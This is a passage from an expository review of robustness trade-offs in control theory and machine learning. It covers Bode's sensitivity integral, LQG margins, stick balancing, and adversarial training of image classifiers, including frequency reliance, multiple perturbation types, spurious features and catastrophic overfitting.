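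Grauer checked the argument against detailed models of the aircraft, whose peaks ranged from 1.3 to 2.7. He agreed that an available bandwidth of 40 rad/s was appropriate, but he traced it to the actuators and the control law together, whereas Stein had attributed it mainly to vibrations of the airframe. In one model, adding a filter that compensates for lag raised the effective bandwidth from about 16 to 40 rad/s and lowered the peak. The integral did not change, but the amplification could be spread over a wider range of frequencies.

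When Grauer applied the method to the X-59, a newer supersonic aircraft, it suggested poorer robustness than direct checks of the margins did. He concluded that the method gives useful insight but is too imprecise to set limits for a particular design. The conservation law is exact for a linear loop, but how much harm it causes depends on details the law leaves out.

### Optimal controllers with no guaranteed margin

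Bode's integral limits every controller, but optimisation can produce one far more fragile than the integral requires. The standard example is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller. It is designed for a linear plant with Gaussian noise, and it minimises the expected squared error plus the squared control effort. It cannot observe the plant's full state, so it estimates the state from noisy measurements and acts on the estimate.

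If a controller can measure the full state exactly, the corresponding optimal design has good guaranteed margins. Engineers wanted to know what the guarantees were for LQG. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, answered in an abstract that reads, in full, "There are none." Doyle, who later developed highly optimized tolerance with Carlson, proved it with a plant that has only two state variables. Let $m$ be the actual strength of the actuator divided by the strength the designer assumed. In his example, the loop can be stable only if

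$$m < 1 + \frac{1}{df}, \qquad d = 2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}, \qquad f = 2+\sqrt{4+q}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the intensity of the noise that the designer expects to disturb the plant, and $q$ is the weight on errors relative to control effort. Raising either shrinks the tolerance towards zero.

This is a small, exact case of hardening that does net harm. With $q = 1000$, a controller designed for noise of intensity 1 stays stable until the actuator is 0.7% stronger than expected. A controller designed for noise of intensity 1,000 becomes unstable at just under 0.09%. An actuator 0.5% stronger than expected would therefore destabilise the controller designed for heavy noise but not the one designed for light noise. Doyle points out that control engineers had often treated both adjustments as informal ways of improving a design. He also suggested that adding certain fictitious noises when designing the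 estimator might improve the margins, so the kind of noise a designer plans for matters as well as the amount.

H-infinity design addresses the problem by including model error in the specification. The $H_\infty$ norm of a loop is its largest amplification at any frequency. The designer describes the plant as a nominal model plus an unknown error $\Delta$ of limited size, and looks for the controller with the smallest worst-case norm over every allowed $\Delta$. Adversarial training has the same structure. For linear systems, however, engineers can often prove that the loop stays stable for every allowed $\Delta$, which they usually cannot do for a neural network. The proof does not cover errors outside the allowed set, and the design must still obey Bode's integral.

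### Balancing a stick

Some loops are fragile whatever the controller does. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, model a person balancing a stick on one hand as a pendulum on a moving cart. Their main concern is errors in what the person sees, so they study the complementary sensitivity $T = 1 - S$, which describes how far sensor noise moves the stick. They prove that its peak is at least $e^F$, where

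$$F = \tau p + \ln\left|\frac{p+q}{p-q}\right|$$

Here $\tau$ is the delay between seeing and moving, $p$ is the unstable pole, which is larger for shorter sticks, and $q$ is a zero that depends on where the person looks. If they look at the top of the stick, the second term disappears. If they can see only a lower point, that point can appear still while the stick is swinging, and $q$ moves towards $p$.

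With their arm mass of 3.25 kg, a 0.1 kg stick with an effective length of 1 metre, and a typical delay of 0.3 seconds, the peak is at least 2.6 when the person looks at the top of the stick. Halving the stick's length raises this minimum to 3.9, and keeping the original length but looking halfway up raises it to about 16. Anyone can check the direction of these effects at home with an extendable pointer and a cap that blocks the view of the top.

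$T$ also has a waterbed effect. A weighted average of $\ln|T|$ over all frequencies must be at least $F$, and the weights shrink as frequency rises. The balancer therefore cannot make the amplification negligible by spreading it over very high frequencies, as Bode's integral for $S$ allows. Practice can lower $F$ only by shortening the delay, while looking higher up the stick lowers $F$ directly.

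### The price of planning for an adversary

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, combined ordinary noise with an adversary that pushes the system in the most damaging way its limited energy allows. They derived the best controller and compared it with one optimised for noise alone. When only noise is present, the extra cost of having planned for the adversary lies between two bounds:

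$$c_1\,\frac{\sigma_w^2\,\eta^2}{\gamma^4} \;\le\; \text{extra cost} \;\le\; c_2\,\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\gamma^4\,\nu}$$

The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ absorb other properties of the system, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the noise variance. The bounds hold when $\gamma$, which shrinks as the adversary gets stronger, is large enough. The quantity $\nu$ measures how easily the controller can move the system in its least controllable direction, and $\eta$ measures how strongly disturbances can move the system under the ordinary controller. Robustness sacrifices little ordinary performance when the controller can easily push the system in every direction, but much more when disturbances can move the system strongly. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (2023) extends the analysis to controllers that cannot see the full state, and finds that poor control and poor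 observation compound each other.

These theorems bound a loss of *ordinary* performance, like the fall from 90 to 85 in the undisturbed column of the first section's table. They do not predict a new weakness to some untrained disturbance. Lee and colleagues found a case where adversarial robustness helped against a disturbance the controller was not designed for. They tested four controllers on a linear model of a Boeing 747. With plain noise, the controller optimised for noise did best, and the adversarially robust one came close. When the average of the noise drifted slowly up and down, the adversarially robust controller beat the other three. This drift was fairly similar to the worst-case push that the controller had been designed against, since both add a deterministic push to random noise.

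### When a learned policy obeys the law

A reinforcement-learning agent that learns to control a plant without a model of it is still subject to these limits. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, gave a version of Doyle's example to a simple policy-search algorithm, with 30,000 random starting points. The best policy's cost was only 8.3% above the optimum, but the controlled system would become unstable if the plant's gain rose by 1.1% or fell by 3.7%. The exact LQG optimum tolerated even less, a rise of 0.07% or a fall of 2%.

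Venkataraman and Seiler then added random perturbations at the plant's input during training. This improved the margins, and larger perturbations increased robustness further but reduced performance. They calculated the margins from a model of the plant, which a trainer may not have. *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2019) later proposed estimating gain and delay margins from data, so that trainers could weigh them against performance directly on hardware.

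In *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested the stick-balancing limit on learned controllers. They simulated a camera view of a one-metre pole on a cart and hid increasing amounts of the pole from the top down. For their cart, Leong and Doyle's formula without delay gives a minimum peak of 1 when the tip is visible and 3.7 when the highest visible point is at 0.7 metres. As more of the pole was hidden, both reinforcement-learning policies and H-infinity controllers built from learned models needed more data, performed worse and were more affected by camera noise. These results support the limit but do not directly test the waterbed effect in training, because Xu and colleagues did not harden the controllers against one disturbance and test them on another.

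The argument for applying Bode's integral to a learned policy is that the control loop is approximately linear near an operating point. Suppose a robot has learned to stand still. For small enough pushes, a smooth neural network changes its motor commands roughly in proportion to changes in its inputs, and the robot's body responds roughly in proportion to the commands. The loop therefore has a sensitivity function, and if further training makes the robot steadier against slow pushes, its response to pushes at some other frequencies must get worse. Faster motors or better sensors can reduce this tradeoff, but more training data, a larger network or more computing time cannot remove it.

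Most policies run on computers that act in discrete steps, so the integral takes a different form. Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019) show in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* that the discrete-time constraint again depends on the unstable poles. The integral covers frequencies only up to half the sampling rate, so the amplification must fall within a finite band even with perfect hardware.

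A robot leaves the linear range when a hard shove makes it step or fall, or when its policy switches abruptly between full power in one direction and the other. Xu and colleagues note that related bounds exist for nonlinear controllers of linear plants, but a stumbling robot is not a linear plant. Many disturbances, such as a broken motor or an icy floor, also change the plant rather than adding a signal to the loop. The stability margin indicates how much small change of this kind the loop can tolerate, but Bode's integral doesn't show whether training against gusts makes a robot better or worse on ice.

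An image classifier has no such loop, because its answer does not affect the next photograph it receives. It therefore has no sensitivity function of this kind, and the frequencies researchers use to describe patterns in images are a different kind of frequency. If adversarial training makes a classifier worse at recognising foggy photographs, the cause must be what the network has learned.

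## How adversarial training changes what a network relies on

An image classifier can usually recognise an object from several cues, such as its outline, its texture and its usual background. Adversarial training penalises the network for relying on cues that the attack can alter, so it comes to rely more on the others. If a later disturbance damages those other cues, the network can do worse than one trained without attacks.

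### From fine detail to broad patterns

Any image is a sum of wave patterns. The low spatial frequencies are gradual changes in brightness, such as the shading across a sky, and the high ones are fine detail, such as fur or grain. Networks can learn a surprising amount from either alone. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained networks on filtered photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. The networks scored above 30% on images blurred into blobs of colour, and about 50% on images that kept only fine detail people can barely see.

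Their study set out to explain a puzzling result from *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). That paper compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with two others, one trained on images with random Gaussian noise added to every pixel and the adversarially trained network released by Mądry and colleagues. On Hendrycks and Dietterich's corrupted images, the other two networks did better than the ordinary one with noise and many kinds of blur, but much worse with fog and changes in contrast. Under the most severe contrast change, the ordinary network's accuracy was 85.66%, while the adversarially trained network's was 55.29%.

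Yin and colleagues suspected that the answer lay in the frequencies each corruption affects. Fog and contrast changes mostly alter the low frequencies. Random noise affects all frequencies equally, and since natural images contain little high-frequency content, noise swamps their fine detail first. To test the idea, they added one wave at a time to each image:

$$\tilde{X} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

Here $X$ is the image, $U_{i,j}$ is a wave pattern with a single frequency and direction, scaled to an ℓ2 norm of 1, $v$ sets the wave's strength, and $r$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$. The researchers measured each network's error rate on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images for each wave and plotted the results as a map of the network's sensitivity.

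The ordinary network was highly sensitive to every frequency except the lowest. Both hardened networks did far better at the higher frequencies and somewhat worse at the lowest. Tests with random noise limited to certain frequencies gave the same result. When the noise contained only the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either hardened one.

Yin and colleagues also tested their own networks on CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-10. The table shows some of the accuracies, in per cent, averaged over the five strengths of each corruption.

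| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with Gaussian noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 |

Both hardened networks lost accuracy in fog and under contrast changes. Training with noise gives the clearest evidence of a new, specific weakness, because it lowered accuracy by less than 3 points on undisturbed images but by 18 in fog and 25 under contrast changes. Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 9 points on undisturbed images, so about half of its 17-point loss in fog could reflect a general decline. Its average loss under contrast changes was 5 points, less than its loss on undisturbed images.

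This fall is much smaller than the 30-point fall at the most severe contrast. The two tests evidently used different networks or images, because the ordinary network in the earlier test scored higher at the most severe contrast than the ordinary network in this test scored on average. Both tests found an effect in the same direction, but its size under contrast changes is uncertain.

The strongest support for the frequency account comes from networks with no adversarial training. Yin and colleagues put a filter in front of an ImageNet network to force it to rely on particular frequencies. Removing the lowest frequencies raised accuracy from 57.2% to 64.6% in fog and from 44.5% to 49.1% under contrast changes. Removing the high frequencies instead lowered those accuracies to 40.3% and 34.7%. On CIFAR-10, however, removing the lowest frequencies lowered accuracy under every corruption.

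Later work has found the same link. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) compared ℓ2 adversarial training with Gaussian noise and with gradient regularisation, which penalises a network if small changes to the input alter its loss sharply. All three lowered accuracy under fog and contrast changes, so the problem is not unique to adversarial training. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) suggests that classifiers fail in fog because they learn shortcuts from low frequencies. Removing those frequencies improved accuracy in fog by up to 40%.

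### Where the frequency account falls short

Yin and colleagues tested whether training on low-frequency noise protects a network against fog. They trained one on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, as they expected, but less accurate in fog. In the thickest fog its accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for the ordinary network. Two disturbances can therefore have the same frequencies and still affect a network very differently.

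Natural images hold most of their content in the low frequencies, so Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail without losing much, but cannot ignore broad patterns so easily. This would explain why training against high-frequency disturbances works well and training against low-frequency ones does not.

Relying on low frequencies is also not enough to make a network robust to attack. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) compared networks biased towards low frequencies with "neurally guided" ones, whose training draws on brain data. The biased networks shifted their reliance on frequencies two to four times as far as the neurally guided ones did, but gained only modest robustness. The shift towards low frequencies may therefore be a side effect of adversarial training rather than the source of its protection.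 If so, another method might provide the protection without the weakness to fog.

The type of network also affects which frequencies of an attack do damage. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed all but the lowest frequencies from attacked images, then gradually restored the rest. With ordinary convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, the attack did almost no damage until the middle and high frequencies returned. As those frequencies were restored, accuracy rose to about 40% and then fell to zero. With vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare them, the attack's low and middle frequencies already did damage. Yin and colleagues studied only convolutional networks, so their account may not apply to a hardened transformer.

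Chen and colleagues found that in adversarially trained convolutional networks, the low and middle frequencies of an attack did damage from the start. This agrees with Yin and colleagues' finding that successful attacks on adversarially trained networks have a spectrum like that of natural images. Attacks on broad patterns still work after training has made a network resistant to changes in fine detail.

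More varied training reduced the problem. AutoAugment is a mixture of image transformations tuned for accuracy on ordinary images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes, which resemble corruptions in the test, and trained a network on the rest. The network scored 94.6% in fog and 95.3% under contrast changes, and beat ordinary training on every corruption but one. It still did worse than the ordinary network at some individual frequencies, a weakness that the standard set of corruptions had not revealed.

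### Attacks that require opposite defences

We can group the features a network can use by frequency or, more generally, by which attacks can alter them. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, constructed a problem in which any classifier that resists one type of attack must be vulnerable to another. They call such pairs of attacks *mutually exclusive perturbations*.

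The classifier has to predict a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, from one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature $x_0$ equals $y$ with probability $p_0$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of the $d$ weak features is $y\eta$ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, where $\eta = \alpha/\sqrt{d}$ is very small. A single weak feature carries almost no information about $y$, but averaging thousands of them reduces the noise.

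An ℓ∞ attack can change every feature slightly. A shift of $2\eta$ is enough to turn each weak feature's average from $\eta$ into $-\eta$, which makes the whole group point to the wrong label, but it barely affects $x_0$. An ℓ1 attack limits the total change across all features. A total of 2 is enough to flip $x_0$ from $+1$ to $-1$, but it has almost no effect when spread over thousands of weak features. A classifier that relies on $x_0$ therefore resists the ℓ∞ attack but not the ℓ1 attack, and the reverse is true of one that relies on the weak features.

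For example, if there are 10,000 weak features, with $\alpha = 2$ and $p_0 = 0.95$, then $\eta = 0.02$, so the ℓ∞ attack has size 0.04. The table gives the percentage accuracy of three classifiers. The first weights all the features to be most accurate on undisturbed inputs.

| Classifier | Undisturbed | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all features | 99.2 | 9.3 | 87.3 |
| Uses only the strong feature | 95.0 | 95.0 | 0 |
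| Uses only the weak features | 97.7 | 2.3 | 97.6 |

A designer who hardens the system against ℓ∞ attacks will choose the second classifier. Accuracy under those attacks rises from 9% to 95%, but accuracy under ℓ1 attacks falls from 87% to zero. Hardening does net harm here even with no shortage of data, computing power or network capacity.

No classifier can withstand both attacks, because together they can make the two labels look identical. Suppose the true label is $+1$ and the ℓ∞ attack shifts the weak features. The classifier receives a strong feature that usually equals $+1$ and weak features that average $-\eta$. If the true label is instead $-1$ and the ℓ1 attack flips the strong feature, the classifier receives the same distribution of inputs. It must give the same answer to the same input in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. The same argument applies with the labels exchanged.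 The error rates under the two attacks therefore average at least 50%, which is no better than always guessing $+1$.

Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for ℓ∞ attacks combined with small rotations and shifts of the image. A shift can move the strong feature to one of $N$ positions, hiding it among the weak ones. The average error is then at least 50% minus a term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$.

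These results depend on the sizes of the attacks. If the ℓ1 attack were only of size 0.5, it could not flip the strong feature, and a classifier that used this feature alone would resist both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh caution that their distribution is much simpler than real data. Their example shows that net harm can be unavoidable, but experiments are needed to find out whether photographs have this structure.

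### Training on several attacks at once

Tramèr and Boneh looked for the same conflict in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network had 0% accuracy under both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. Training against ℓ∞ attacks raised accuracy to 71% under those attacks and to about 19% under ℓ1 attacks. Training against ℓ1 attacks raised accuracy to 66% under those attacks and to 53% under ℓ∞ attacks. Each kind of training therefore gave some protection against the other attack, and ℓ1 training gave quite a lot, whereas the toy problem would predict none. However, because the ordinary network already had 0% accuracy, the comparison could not have shown that training against one attack made a network more vulnerable to the other.

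Researchers have tried two strategies for defending a network against several attacks. The "max" strategy runs every attack on each training image and trains on the result with the highest loss. The "avg" strategy trains on all the results. Both made networks more robust to the combined threat than training on any single attack did, but the networks were usually 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate against each attack than a network trained on that attack alone. On CIFAR-10, the "max" network classified 61.1% of images correctly whichever of the two attacks it faced. A single network could have reached 66.2% if defending against one attack did not interfere with defending against the other.

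On MNIST, the network did much worse, scoring only about 50% against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together, although separate networks could resist each attack well. One reason is *gradient masking*, in which training hides a weakness from the attack supposed to find it. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, with a value of zero. The network learned first-layer filters that ignore any pixel with a value below the largest change the ℓ∞ attack could make, so that attack could not activate the filters.

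An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack can fool the network by pushing a few pixels past the threshold. But the usual attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change raises the loss, and below the threshold a small change has no effect. These attacks failed, so the network looked secure during training, but attacks that don't use gradients fooled it. A trainer who tests a hardened network only with the attacks used in training can miss how fragile it is, even to kinds of disturbance included in that training.

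A combination of attacks can be unexpected even when a network was trained on each of them. Tramèr and Boneh tested networks trained on both ℓ∞ attacks and rotations by applying a weaker version of each at the same time. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Combining ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks did less damage, lowering accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 61.1% to 58.0%.

Combining attacks in training lowered accuracy partly because of the training method. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, noted that the earlier strategies run each attack separately from start to finish. Their method, multi steepest descent, builds a single attack by trying an ℓ∞ move, an ℓ2 move and an ℓ1 move at every step and keeping whichever raises the loss most. The table shows their accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent.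 In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network withstood all the attacks.

| Training | Undisturbed | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| "Max" strategy | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| "Avg" strategy | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

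On CIFAR-10, multi steepest descent raised accuracy under all attacks from 40.6% to 47.0%. The resulting network was 2.7 points less accurate than the specialist under ℓ∞ attacks and 2.7 points more accurate than the specialist under ℓ2 attacks, so little of the conflict remained at these attack sizes. On MNIST the improvement was larger, from 42.1% to 58.4%, but accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks was only 62.7%, compared with 90.3% for the specialist. Better training can recover some of the lost accuracy, but how much remains lost varies greatly with the data.

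Training against only one type of attack can leave a network much more vulnerable to others. In the table, the network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks did 37 points worse under ℓ1 attacks than the network trained on all three types. The forest with firebreaks concentrated in one half was similarly vulnerable to fires in the other half.

### Relying on cues that may not last

Adversarial training can also increase a network's reliance on *spurious features*, cues that predict the answer in the training data but need not do so elsewhere. If most training photographs of cows show grass, for instance, grass helps identify the cows in those photographs but not a cow on a beach. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) showed this effect in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*. Many researchers had blamed spurious features for networks' vulnerability to attack,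 which would suggest that adversarial training reduces reliance on them.

Their analysis uses linear regression, in which the model predicts a number $y$ by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. An attacker who can change the features by $\delta$, with ℓp size at most $\epsilon$, will push the prediction as far as possible from the right answer. The worst squared error is

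$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon}\big(y - \langle x+\delta,\, w\rangle\big)^2 = \big(|y - \langle x, w\rangle| + \epsilon\,\|w\|_q\big)^2, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1$$

The attack therefore adds a penalty that depends only on the weights. This penalty is proportional to the Euclidean length of the weight vector for ℓ2 attacks, the size of the largest weight for ℓ1 attacks, and the sum of the absolute weights for ℓ∞ attacks.

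When the features and noise are Gaussian, averaging over the data gives the main theorem:

$$L(w) = (1-c^2)\,\sigma^2 + \big(c\,\sigma + \epsilon\,\|w\|_q\big)^2, \qquad c = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the ordinary mean squared error. The true weights, which are zero for every spurious feature, minimise the loss when there is no attack. An attack generally moves the minimum, so the weights on spurious features may no longer be zero.

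An example with two features shows why. Suppose $y = x_1$ exactly, where the core feature $x_1$ has variance 1, and the spurious feature $x_2$ is a copy of $x_1$ with added noise of variance 0.04. A model with weights $(1, 0)$ uses only $x_1$ and makes no errors. A model with weights $(0.5, 0.5)$ uses both features and has a mean squared error of 0.01, so ordinary training favours the first model.

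Adding an ℓ2 attack of size 0.5 makes the loss the mean of $(|\text{error}| + 0.5\,\|w\|_2)^2$. Weights $(1, 0)$ have length 1 and give a loss of 0.25, while weights $(0.5, 0.5)$ have length 0.71 and give a loss of 0.19. The attacker can put the whole perturbation into one feature against the first model, but has to split it between two features against the second. Training therefore favours a model that uses the cue. The best weights are close to 0.6 on $x_1$ and 0.4 on $x_2$.

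Now suppose the cue $x_2$ keeps the same variance but is no longer related to $y$. With no attacker present, this change does not affect the unhardened model, which uses only $x_1$ and still has a squared error of 0. The hardened model, with weights $(0.5, 0.5)$, has a squared error of 0.51, so hardening has caused net harm under this disturbance.

The type of attack determines whether this happens. The table gives the training loss of each model under attacks of size 0.5.

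| Attack in training | Core feature only, $(1, 0)$ | Both features, $(0.5, 0.5)$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.01 |
| ℓ1 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| ℓ2 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.25 | 0.34 |

Under ℓ∞ attacks, the absolute weights add up to 1 in both models, so the penalty is the same and spreading the weight no longer reduces it. The attacker can change both features by the full amount at once, so it gains no advantage against a model that uses only one. Training therefore favors the core feature, because it predicts $y$ better.

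This protection fails if the spurious feature has a larger scale. If $x_2$ were measured in units that made it three times as large, a weight of 0.17 would affect the prediction as much as 0.5 does now. The same ℓ∞ attack would then do less damage through $x_2$, and the loss of the model that uses both features would fall from 0.34 to 0.17, below that of the model that uses only $x_1$. In simulations with two core and three spurious features, Moayeri and colleagues found that models trained against ℓ∞ attacks relied on the spurious features only when those features had a larger scale.

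Networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks tend to depend on a few important pixels, perhaps because a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights does not favor spreading them. *Releasing Inequality Phenomena in L∞-Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation* (Chen, Dong and Xie, 2023) describes such networks as vulnerable when those pixels are noisy or covered. Its proposed method makes the network rely on pixels more evenly, which cut error rates by up to 60% when the important pixels were noisy and by up to 16.5% when they were covered, while preserving robustness to ℓ∞ attacks.

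### Backgrounds in real photographs

Moayeri and colleagues tested whether the linear theory describes real networks, using 20 networks trained on ImageNet against ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks of five strengths. In one test, they pasted objects onto backgrounds taken either from another image of the same class or from a random image, and measured how much accuracy fell with the random backgrounds. Nine of the ten ℓ2-trained networks lost more accuracy than ordinarily trained ones, but only five of the ten ℓ∞-trained networks did. For the larger type of network, the relative loss was 18.9% after the strongest ℓ2 training, compared with 9.7% after ordinary training.

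Another test used Waterbirds, a set of images in which 95% of the training examples show water birds over water or land birds over land. Moayeri and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network on these images, then tested it on birds over the unusual background. All the ℓ2-trained networks and 60% of the ℓ∞-trained ones had a larger accuracy gap between usual and unusual backgrounds than ordinary networks. In both tests, the gap generally widened as the attacks used in training became stronger.

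Gaps like these measure how far accuracy drops, not how high it is, and adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Moayeri and colleagues therefore compared accuracy on ImageNet with accuracy on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings. The ratio of ObjectNet to ImageNet accuracy was lower for adversarially trained networks, so their accuracy on ObjectNet fell by more than a general decline would explain. The corresponding ratio for images with common corruptions, which damage both the object and its background, stayed roughly constant. That ratio averages over many corruptions, so it could hide a weakness to fog in particular.

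They also tested the reverse, whether adding a spurious feature improves robustness. They tinted CIFAR-10 images slightly red or green, matching the tint to the class in most cases, and trained networks on them without any attacks. The more reliable the tint was, the more accurate the networks were under attack, as long as the test images had it too. Some spurious features therefore protect a network, which explains why adversarial training would favour them.

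### When the trade-off reverses

Later theory adds conditions under which adversarial perturbations reduce reliance on a spurious cue. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) studied a classifier with one core feature and one spurious feature. They varied how often the spurious feature agrees with the label in training and how easily each feature separates the two classes, meaning how far apart its class averages are relative to its noise. They tested the classifier on balanced data, in which the spurious feature carries no information about the label.

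Training with either ℓ2 or ℓ∞ perturbations could lower accuracy on the balanced data when the spurious feature agreed with the label very often and was easier to separate than the core feature, as Moayeri and colleagues would expect. But training with ℓ∞ perturbations could raise accuracy when the training data were only moderately biased, so that the spurious feature was helpful but far from reliable, or when the data were heavily biased but the core feature was easier to separate.

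The second case makes sense given what an ℓ∞ perturbation does to each feature. Suppose the core feature averages 2 for one class and $-2$ for the other, the spurious feature averages 0.5 and $-0.5$, and the noise is the same for both. A perturbation of 0.1 moves both features' averages 0.1 towards the other class. The core feature loses a twentieth of its signal and the spurious feature loses a fifth, so the core feature becomes relatively more useful. An ℓ2 perturbation instead mostly changes the feature that the classifier weights most heavily, so training against it pushes the classifier to rely more on the other feature.

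These findings rest on a simplified version of adversarial training. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on clean data, used it once to perturb the training set, and trained a second classifier on the result, whereas real adversarial training recomputes the attack at every step as the network changes. They also ran the step-by-step version and got matching results, but they have no full theory for it. All their experiments used linear classifiers and artificial Gaussian data with two features, and the theoretical results they plotted assume a very small perturbation of 0.01. They didn't test photographs because nobody has a good way to measure how separable a background or an outline is in real images. These conditions therefore can't yet be used to predict whether ℓ∞ training will make a particular network rely more or less on the background.

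## When protection carries over to untrained disturbances

Adversarial training can fail to protect a network even against other changes of the same type and size. In the extreme case, called *catastrophic overfitting*, the network becomes highly resistant to the attack used in training, but a slightly more careful attack defeats it completely.

### Resistance to a single attack

Catastrophic overfitting usually appears when trainers try to save computing time. An attack that takes ten steps needs ten gradient calculations for every batch of images, which makes training roughly ten times slower. The cheapest alternative is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step:

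$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

For each pixel, the method computes whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss, then changes it by the full permitted amount $\epsilon$ in that direction. If the loss were linear over the permitted range, no other change within it would raise the loss more.

*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network this way, allowing each pixel to change by up to 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The network classified 85% of undisturbed images correctly, but none under a 50-step attack of the same size.

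The collapse is sudden. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed a network through training and found that the collapse happened around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Accuracy under a multi-step attack fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under the one-step attack jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so anyone tracking only the one-step attack would have thought the network had become more robust.

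To find the cause, they measured how quickly the gradient of the loss changes near an image. *Gradient alignment* is the average cosine of the angle between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point within the permitted range. It equals 1 if the loss is linear there and is close to 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. During the collapse it fell from 0.95 to 0.05. The gradient at the original image then no longer reliably indicated where the loss was high, so the one-step attack produced harmless changes. A multi-step attack recalculates the gradient at each step and can still find damaging changes. Once the training attack stops doing damage, the network is in effect training on undisturbed images, and training no longer restores its robustness.

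Wong and colleagues had suggested another cause, closer to the engineers' thesis. A one-step attack always changes every pixel by the full amount, so the network might overfit to extreme changes and remain vulnerable to intermediate ones. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training a network against a ten-step attack and forcing the attack's final changes to the same extremes. This network was as robust as one trained on the ordinary ten-step attack (50.6% against 50.5%). Training on a narrow part of the permitted range therefore didn't make the network less robust, as long as the attack found the most damaging changes in that part.

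The collapse also occurred in a small network with a single layer of four filters, one of which had become an edge detector that amplifies fine noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

Catastrophic overfitting is an extreme case of protection failing to carry over, in which further training also destroys robustness that the network had already gained. The failure is not strictly novel, because the multi-step attack stays within the perturbation set that the trainers had in mind. The network also ends up no worse than an unhardened one, which such attacks also fool almost every time.

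### Preventing the collapse

To fix this, Wong and colleagues started the single step from a random point in the permitted range. With a step of 10/255, this raised accuracy under the 50-step attack from 0% to 46%. Training took 12 minutes, compared with 69 minutes for a seven-step method that reached 51%. But with a step of 16/255, accuracy fell back to 0%.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that the random start helps mainly by making the changes smaller on average, which keeps them in a region where the loss is closer to linear. Shortening the step from 8/255 to 7/255, with no randomness, worked equally well. The random start stopped working when the permitted change reached 10/255. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that the random start only postponed the collapse, from about epoch 20 to epoch 70.

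*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) suggests that the random start also helps training recover after a collapse. In its experiment, one-step training without a random start switched to a multi-step attack for a few batches whenever a collapse began. The network lost and regained its robustness several times and was robust at the end.

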